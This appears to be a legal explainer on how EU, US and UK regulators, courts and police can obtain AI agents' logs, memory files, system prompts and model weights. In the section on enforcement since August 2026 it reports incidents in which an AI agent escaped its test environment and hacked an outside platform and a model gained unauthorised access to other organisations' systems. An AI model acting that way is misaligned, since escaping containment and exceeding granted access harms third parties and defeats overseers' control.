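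The GDPR does not cover dead people's personal data, but it lets member states make their own rules for it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her contract with Facebook, including access to her messages. A German heir could make the same argument about an account with an AI provider.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

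If a model's weights contain personal data, the people concerned might have an access right against whoever holds the weights. Hamburg's data-protection authority rejected the premise in a July 2024 discussion paper. It reasoned that a language model breaks text into fragments and stores only mathematical relationships between them, so the weights contain no information about any particular person. In its view, people could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

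The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining training data about people from it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary queries. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain that data.

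The Board's approach seems sounder. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable names, but it is not anonymous if anyone can unpack it. If a short prompt reliably produces a private person's address from the training data, it matters little that the address is stored across billions of numbers. Hamburg's argument is stronger where a model produces a plausible guess, since a correct birthday in an answer does not prove that the model memorised it.

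Later rulings have not settled whether weights are personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether the body holding it can identify the people behind it. By that reasoning, weights might be personal data for the developer, which has the training set, but not for a small firm that downloaded them. Two copyright judgments of November 2025 reached different conclusions about what weights contain, though they concerned different models. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, while the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they stored no images. Since January 2025, California's privacy law has provided that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

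Even if the Board's view prevailed entirely, it would not entitle anyone to the weights. Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of her own data, and the rest of the weights file is not about her. France's regulator, the CNIL, has suggested a more practical approach, in which the developer would query the model with details she supplies to check what it has memorised about her. This test would find nothing about the Lyon booking, but it would be more useful if the employer had retrained an open-weight model on its staff's emails. The employer would then be the controller, and an employee could ask it to run the test.

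## Inspection by European regulators

A regulator can obtain records that an access request won't produce, including an agent's system prompt and sometimes its model's weights. It doesn't have to sue anyone or suspect a crime. But it may inspect records only for the purposes of the law it enforces. An authority that can demand the log of the Lyon booking may also have no power over the developer of the agent's model.

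EU law does not define an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing rules still cover agents, because features such as tool use and multi-step planning add to risks that those rules already address. Without a definition, a regulator has to treat an agent as something the law does define. Data-protection authorities can act if a business's agent handles personal data. National market surveillance authorities and the AI Office divide the supervision of AI systems between them, and the AI Office alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

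### Data-protection authorities

Article 58 of the GDPR, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), lets a data-protection authority order any controller or processor to provide the information the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can also carry out audits, obtain access to all personal data, and enter premises to examine equipment. These powers apply whether or not the agent is high-risk, and regardless of who built its model. They are the broadest inspection powers any European regulator has today over an ordinary business agent.

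Suppose the client's colleague learns that the travel agent read about her hospital stay, and complains to the authority. The authority could order the employer to produce the log of the booking and any memory file that mentions her. It could also demand the system prompt if it needed to know why the agent reads whole messages. The power also covers processors, so the authority could order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over any copy of the log they keep for the employer. The colleague would learn the outcome of her complaint but would not necessarily see the records. If the authority tells her nothing for three months, she can go to court.

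A data protection authority's investigative power under Article 58 of the GDPR might even extend to weights. The European Data Protection Board expects authorities to judge model by model whether weights contain personal data, which they can hardly do without the developer's help. A developer could argue that documentation and test queries are enough, and often they would be. But if the queries gave unclear results, the authority could argue that Article 58 covers "all information necessary" for its tasks and makes no exception for weights.

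An authority can use these powers to find out why the agent booked the wrong day only if the error involves personal data. It must follow national procedure when entering premises, which in some countries means getting a judge's approval first. Member states may also restrict access to records covered by professional secrecy, which would protect much of what a law firm's agent has read.

After an investigation, the authority can order a controller to answer an access request it wrongly refused, or to stop using the data. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. Not every authority is as active, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* mentions criticism that some lack resources and apply the GDPR inconsistently. Even so, a complaint is usually cheaper than a lawsuit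 for someone whose employer has ignored her access request.

### National authorities under the AI Act

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on the market comply with EU rules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* gives them their basic powers. They can demand documents and technical data, inspect without warning, enter business premises and take copies. They can also buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

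*Article 74* of the amended AI Act (European Commission online edition) extends these powers to AI systems and the companies that deploy them. An official could, for example, open an account under an assumed name and test a commercial agent remotely. The employer's travel agent isn't for sale, so the official would have to ask the employer for access.

The authority may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few duties on an AI agent that books travel. Since August 2026, certain AI systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An authority could therefore investigate if the agent had written to the client as though it were a member of staff, but it could not demand the log merely because the agent had booked the wrong day.

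An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, and the Act gives authorities more access to such systems. Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs the provider controls. If an employer bought the agent and keeps the logs itself, the authority would have to use its general powers to get them from the employer. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the system's training, validation and testing datasets, as far as the authority's tasks require.

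Source code is harder to get, because the authority must need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and must already have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. If a hiring agent seemed to reject everyone with a career break, the authority would start with the agent's logs and test results. It could ask for the code only if those did not show whether the agent met the requirements.

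Article 74 of the AI Act does not mention weights. An authority could argue that they are a kind of source code, but the Commission's rules on access to models list the two separately. The authority's general power to demand technical data may be a better basis. The company under inspection often won't have the weights, because it built its agent on another firm's model. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, and has made every appropriate effort to get it, can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, but this may be an explanation rather than access to the weights.

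Each member state chooses its authorities, within limits. Financial supervisors normally oversee a bank's credit-scoring agent. Data-protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, oversee high-risk systems used in policing, border control and justice.

Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can request documents under Article 77. Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for the documents where necessary. An equality body could get the hiring agent's documentation this way. According to the amendments' recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, these bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. Where an equality body has that power, a direct request is probably quicker.

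### The AI Office's power to inspect agents

The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in July 2026, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of agents built on a model developed by the agent's provider or another company in its corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some agents, including those that help run critical infrastructure and those in products that EU safety law already regulates, even if one company built both the agent and its model.

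Article 75a of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority and some of its own. It can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request but must not answer it falsely. The Office can also order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it. Its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers. They can also seal rooms and records during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

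As with retention orders, the Office can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation. A complaint can be enough to prompt their use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a tool that anyone can use to submit a complaint, and a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report breaches.

The Office could order OpenAI to produce ChatGPT agent's logs and explain how the agent's memory works. Its officials could search OpenAI's premises in Ireland but not in San Francisco, because the power of entry covers only the EU. The power to order access to a system is not worded with that limit, so the Office would probably rely on remote access for anything stored in America. A company that defies a binding information request or refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily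 income or turnover for each day of delay.

The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. A user who is suing the provider therefore probably cannot get the Office's copy of a log to use in the lawsuit.

### Access to models and their weights

The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models, regardless of who builds agents on them. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control). A warning from the Office's advisory panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation.

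Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The Commission filled this in with Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July. A decision requesting access may now cover:

- the programming interface, through which customers also use the model;
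- internal access;
- source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with the model.

System state could be the most useful item for finding out why an agent did something. The regulation does not define the term, but it presumably covers the text in the model's context and the model's internal calculations at a given step. With this access, an evaluator could stop a test agent after it has read the client's email, change the meeting date, and see whether the booking changes. Weights would let the evaluator study the model's internal workings in more depth. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help show whether the model under test is the version customers use.

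Access may be as extensive as any the developer gives its own employees, and the wording permits more. Employees can often use versions that outsiders can't, such as a model without the filters that block dangerous answers. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which prevents the developer from offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

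The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work, because a developer that could read the test questions might train its next version to pass them. But records of who has accessed the weights help protect them from theft, and without those records a leak during an evaluation would be harder to trace. The regulation therefore allows the Commission to require this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation demand. An independent body could keep the access records instead, which the regulation neither requires nor rules out.

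A Commission decision requiring access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. A study of whether a model can break into computer networks might justify access to weights, but a check on the developer's copyright policy would be unlikely to. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their links with AI companies, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

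Article 92 is poorly suited to obtaining one customer's log, because its purpose is to evaluate the model. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure might still come across customers' conversations, and EU data-protection law would apply to anything they read.

### Which authority supervises which agent

Several authorities can be responsible for the same agent under the AI Act, each for a different company.

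| Agent | Company that supplies the agent | Business that uses it | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent used at home | AI Office | None: personal use | AI Office |
| ChatGPT agent used by an employer's staff | AI Office | National authority | AI Office |
| Employer's own travel agent, built on Claude | National authority | National authority | AI Office |
| Bank's own credit-scoring agent, built on another firm's model | Usually the financial supervisor | Usually the financial supervisor | AI Office |
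| Agent that a developer builds on its own model and uses in-house | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

Data-protection authorities can act against any of these businesses as well, if the agent handles personal data.

When an employer gives its staff ChatGPT agent, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer. The Office supervises a deployer, such as the employer, only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A complaint about how the employer uses the agent should go to the national authority, and one about the product should go to the Office. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Many logs would be gone by then, so the national authority should ask for a retention order in the same request.

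Hosted services such as Claude Managed Agents make this division less clear. A customer that puts a hosted agent into service under its own name is probably the provider, which would make the national authority responsible. Anthropic's part in building the system could support the opposite view.

### Agents that regulators cannot yet inspect

Like the logging duties, Article 21 does not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so an authority can't yet use it to get a hiring agent's logs. Article 74 already applies, but its rules on datasets and source code concern high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define those systems are also postponed. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. In the meantime, those authorities can use their general powers to enforce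 the Act's bans and transparency rules.

Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Companies update their agents often, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant change in design, though companies that want to avoid inspection will say it isn't. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

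An employer that told its AI travel agent to rank job applicants might become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amendments, the original provider would have to give the employer documentation and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably put this restriction in their terms. The employer would then have less to show an inspector, and the authority might need the AI Office's help.

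Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act lets a regulator inspect the memory of an agent that someone runs at home purely to plan her holidays. That seems right, since the files could be as intimate as a diary. Regulators can still inspect the companies that supply the agent and its model.

### Limits on inspectors

When the AI Office requests information or access to a model, it must state the legal basis and the purpose. If it asks for every customer's logs to check one faulty feature, the provider has good grounds to object. National authorities must likewise keep their demands proportionate to the suspected breach and the harm it could cause. The European Union adds that where the amendments set conditions on one of the Office's powers, the Office may not avoid those conditions by using a more general power.

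Some countries require a judge's approval before officials enter business premises. The judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, and can ask the Office why it suspects a breach. But the judge can't decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the Office's decision was lawful, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company will therefore find it hard to stop an inspection on the day and may have to challenge it afterwards.

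Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure against it, unless the matter is too urgent. Companies that the AI Office supervises have the same right. Read literally, this rule would give a company two weeks' warning of an order to produce its logs, long enough for some of them to disappear. The authority could first order the company to keep the logs, but that order is also a measure, so the authority would probably have to rely on the exception for urgent matters. Confidentiality rules also restrict what regulators may do with the secrets they obtain.

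### Requests since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine developers up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers.

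The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". For agents, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 requires model developers to supply what the Commission asks for. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients and identifies Article 91 as the legal basis.

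In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The Office sent the requests because it considered the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would allow the Office to evaluate the models.

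The steps reported so far are written requests, not searches of premises or orders to give access to weights. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could go further in extreme cases and restrict, withdraw or recall models.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents at all. One likely reason is that the Act excludes testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that its agent was still in laboratory testing. That argument is weak once the agent has broken into another company's computers, and weaker still if the same model was already on sale in the EU. If the argument succeeded, European regulators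 would have the least access to agents that developers test in-house, even though only those developers have the records.

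## Inspection by American and British regulators

The United States has no agency with a general power to inspect AI systems. An official who wants an agent's log has to use a power that a legislature created for another purpose, such as protecting consumers or keeping banks sound. Baker McKenzie points out that few American laws mention AI agents. Officials' access therefore depends heavily on the operator's line of business. In the travel example, no regulator could routinely read the agent's logs if the employer were an American software company, but examiners could ask for them at their next visit if it were a national bank.

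### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act against a company whose privacy policy is untrue or whose agent does not do what the advertising promises. Its main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena it can issue without a judge's approval.

1. The Commission passes a resolution authorising the investigation, and a commissioner signs the demand. It must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. It can require documents, written answers or testimony, and it can go to anyone likely to have relevant material, including companies that the FTC does not suspect.
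2. The company's lawyers meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days, to negotiate the scope and the deadlines. Most disputes end here.
3. A company that still objects can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand. It has 20 days from receiving the demand, or until the deadline for answering if that is sooner. The petition generally becomes public, which discourages some companies from filing one.
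4. If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Until then the company faces no penalty for refusing, though destroying records to obstruct the investigation is a crime.
5. If the court orders the company to comply and it doesn't, the judge can punish it for contempt.

Courts rarely side with a company that challenges an agency's demand for information. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need proof that anyone broke the law.

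On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

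Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency told Curi (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

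The reported categories don't include weights or customers' conversations, but documents about a security incident could well include the log of the agent that caused it. The FTC could argue that weights are also electronically stored information, but it would have to explain why it needed them to decide whether a company had misled its customers.

If the Stored Communications Act covers an AI provider's chats, which is unsettled, the provider could refuse to hand over the contents of customers' conversations without a warrant, and the FTC cannot get a criminal warrant. The FTC would do better to demand the log from the business that ran the agent. It would still need a consumer-protection reason, and an agent's booking for the wrong day at one employer would probably not be enough. The FTC would have a much better case for reading the logs if thousands of customers had bought the same agent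 on a promise that it never exceeded a spending limit.

The FTC can also order companies to file reports for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it suspects no violation. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. When the FTC settles a case, the settlement often lasts 20 years and lets staff demand compliance records and interview employees, so the agency can keep inspecting the company long after the case is settled.

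### State attorneys general

Every state has its own consumer-protection law, and the state's attorney general usually enforces it. Most attorneys general can issue demands much like the FTC's before suing. In Texas, for example, the recipient has up to 20 days to ask a state court to change the demand or set it aside. The attorney general needs a court order to force an unwilling company to answer.

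An attorney general who has gathered enough evidence can sue, and then gets documents through discovery like any other litigant. Curi reported that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. States often investigate together, so a company may have to answer many of them at once. One state can continue after another has settled.

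These officials are mostly elected, and some use their powers for political ends. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand against a media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. An AI company that had publicly criticised a state's government could make the same argument, but it would need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

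The California Privacy Protection Agency, the nearest American equivalent of a European data-protection authority, can audit businesses covered by the state's privacy law, with or without notice. If a business refuses an audit, the agency can issue a subpoena or ask a court for a warrant.

### Why officials usually can't inspect on the spot

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of a company's records as well as a person's home. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they risked punishment.

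A law that made it a crime to refuse an official who turned up and asked for an agent's logs would fail for the same reason. But the protection is modest, because the city could have used an administrative subpoena, which needs no evidence of a crime, and let the owner contest it. The Court added that an officer who feared tampering could guard the guest register in the meantime. A legislature could adapt that to AI agents by letting an official freeze the logs at once but read them only after the company has had a chance to object.

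American officials can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without the usual warrant if the law sets clear limits on when and how. The US Supreme Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. Developing AI probably doesn't qualify today, since the federal government has regulated it so little. A licensing law would help the government's argument, but the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated even though they need licences.

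*Patel* protects whoever holds the records. If the employer chooses to cooperate, the ruling does not protect the employee whose conversations are in the log, or the client's colleague in hospital.

### Banks and brokers

Some businesses accept regular inspection as a condition of operating, and an inspector entitled to read all of a firm's records may also read those kept by its AI agent. Federal law lets examiners of national banks thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs. They usually visit every 12 or 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners working in their offices full time. If a bank uses an agent to assess loans, the examiners can ask for the agent's logs, its system prompt and the bank's own tests, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing.

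Under the Bank Service Company Act, bank regulators may also examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank, as if the bank had performed them itself. This could cover a cloud firm that hosts the loan agent, and perhaps the developer of its model. The developer could object that supplying a general-purpose model is not a banking service. Even if the regulators won that argument, they could examine only the service to the bank, which would hardly justify taking a copy of the weights.

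The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and its staff can examine a broker's records at any reasonable time. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the firm must keep the email. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the agent's written reasoning, since it wasn't sent to anyone.

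Failing to keep a record can itself be a violation. Since 2021, the SEC has fined firms more than $2 billion in total for not archiving staff's business discussions on WhatsApp and other channels.

### California's and New York's laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Both place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes these two laws and a newer Illinois law as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These provisions do not create a right to inspect a system.

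Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models in-house. These summaries give the state some information about in-house agents, but they contain the developer's conclusions, not the logs behind them.

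Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition is narrow enough that it may not cover a model that only breaks into another company's computers, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

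A developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, could try to subpoena that version. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act now requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The department can send examiners into a New York bank, but the RAISE Act does not give it a similar right over AI developers.

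### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
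|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version released; July original in committee |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding federal safety standards | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

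The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have the government license private verifiers and allow it to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competition between verifiers would keep testing methods up to date. The risk is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, notes that the text would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

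The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards inspection. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. European regulators may struggle to reach a model that its developer is still testing in-house, but evaluators inside the company could test it before employees gave it access to their email or code.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Someone would have to check compliance, and an outsider probably could not do so from published reports.

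A right to test models does not obviously include a right to read the records of an agent at work. When an evaluator tests a model with a fake mailbox, the test creates a new log that contains no real person's messages. But to learn why an employee's agent deleted a database last week, the evaluator would need the log from that agent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal meat inspectors work in slaughterhouses. But both industries had extensive federal regulation, and AI developers could invoke *Patel* against evaluators who demanded records without any opportunity for review. Congress could avoid most of that dispute by giving companies a quick hearing before a judge.

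The bill's sponsors call it a floor for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its emergency powers to stop dangerous models would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028.

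Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts pressure on companies, but without a statute it does not give officials the right to read an agent's logs.

### Britain

In Britain, the ICO can inspect any business agent that handles personal data. Its powers under the Data Protection Act 2018 resemble those of its European counterparts.

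An investigation by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) usually starts with an information notice, which orders a controller or processor to answer questions or hand over information. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal within 28 days and normally need not answer until that period ends. In urgent cases the ICO can shorten the wait to 24 hours. It should do this when the only copy of a log is due for deletion.

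An assessment notice goes further and can require a company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes data. An official could sit with the employer's engineers while the travel agent handled a test email, and see whether it stored the medical details. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to make people attend interviews and to make a company pay for an expert's report.

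If the ICO reasonably suspects a breach, it can demand entry to business premises without notice, and if the company refuses it can ask a judge for a warrant. It had weaker powers in March 2018, when it wanted to search the offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data. Officers entered the building four days after the regulator announced that it would seek a warrant, which would be long enough for an agent to delete a great deal of data.

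The ICO can fine a company that ignores either notice up to 17.5 million pounds or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Destroying or hiding the information after receiving a notice is an offence. The ICO can use these powers only to enforce data-protection law and, like the EU's authorities, would find it hard to enforce entry to an American office.

Other British regulators supervise particular industries. The Financial Conduct Authority can demand a bank's records and make the bank commission a report from an outside expert. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can require the online services it regulates to let it watch their algorithms work in real time.

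The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, cannot compel a developer to show it a model or hand over the log of an agent that has already caused harm. It works by agreement with developers, who decide whether to give it access and how much. CAISI has similar agreements in the United States. Developers have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and good relations with governments.

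### Whether to create a standing inspectorate

Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. An agency can compel an answer with a subpoena, but it has to know what to ask for. The FTC can demand documents about an incident it has read about in the news, but it can't easily do so for one that a developer noticed, judged minor and never mentioned.

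An inspector who visits regularly can also check, before anything goes wrong, that the company keeps logs at all. Bank examiners routinely make similar checks, and few people would want them to wait until a bank had failed.

AI companies object to the burden. The Washington Examiner reported industry criticism of the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Inspectors with access to several companies' weights would also be attractive targets for spies. Qualified inspectors are scarce and often have ties to the industry or its critics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some outside evaluators over their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

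Even regular inspection does not guarantee that anyone acts on the findings. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but, by the Federal Reserve's own account, did not press the bank hard enough to fix them.

Political misuse of inspections is a more serious worry. An administration that disliked a company could do it more damage by sending inspectors into its offices than by issuing a subpoena, which the company could contest in court. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Curi.

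On balance, the case for an inspectorate is strong for the few companies that develop frontier models, because they alone hold the records of their in-house agents and the harm could be very large. It is weak for the many businesses that merely use agents, because inspectors who could routinely read every employer's logs would see far more private correspondence than faults. Testing all developers regularly on the same published schedule would make it harder to single one out. Inspectors could then apply to a judge when they needed to read real users' records.

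## Access by police and intelligence agencies

If a judge agrees, police can take an agent's records without the holder's consent and often without telling the user. They normally have to show some evidence of a crime, which a regulator doesn't. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years that used chatbot histories. An agent's log could be even more useful, because it records payments and messages as well as questions.

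### Warrants and subpoenas to American providers

The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of a communication more strongly than records about it. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a prompt counts as contents even though no human reads it. American courts have treated a browser's exchanges with a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and they have counted search queries as contents. The chatbot's reply also counts as contents because it conveys the substance of the exchange. Pell and Salgado (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* from the Act's history, which suggests that Congress meant to cover people who upload data purely for their own use.

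Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets the rules for government demands. Police need a warrant for contents that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less, which requires showing a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. For older contents, and for those held by a "remote computing service" that stores or processes customers' data, the section still allows a subpoena or a court order if the government notifies the customer. Large providers generally insist on a warrant anyway, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email.

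A prosecutor could still argue that the Act doesn't cover AI providers. Its rule for remote computing services protects a customer's communications only if the provider may not access them for any purpose other than storage and processing, and terms that let a provider train models on chats arguably allow access for another purpose. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports on a panel of lawyers who thought the Act probably covers many chatbots but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. Even if the Act didn't apply, the police might still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment.

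Section 2703 also covers communications "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. That fairly describes a memory file an agent wrote from its user's messages, but as with heirs' access, it is unclear whether such a file is a communication.

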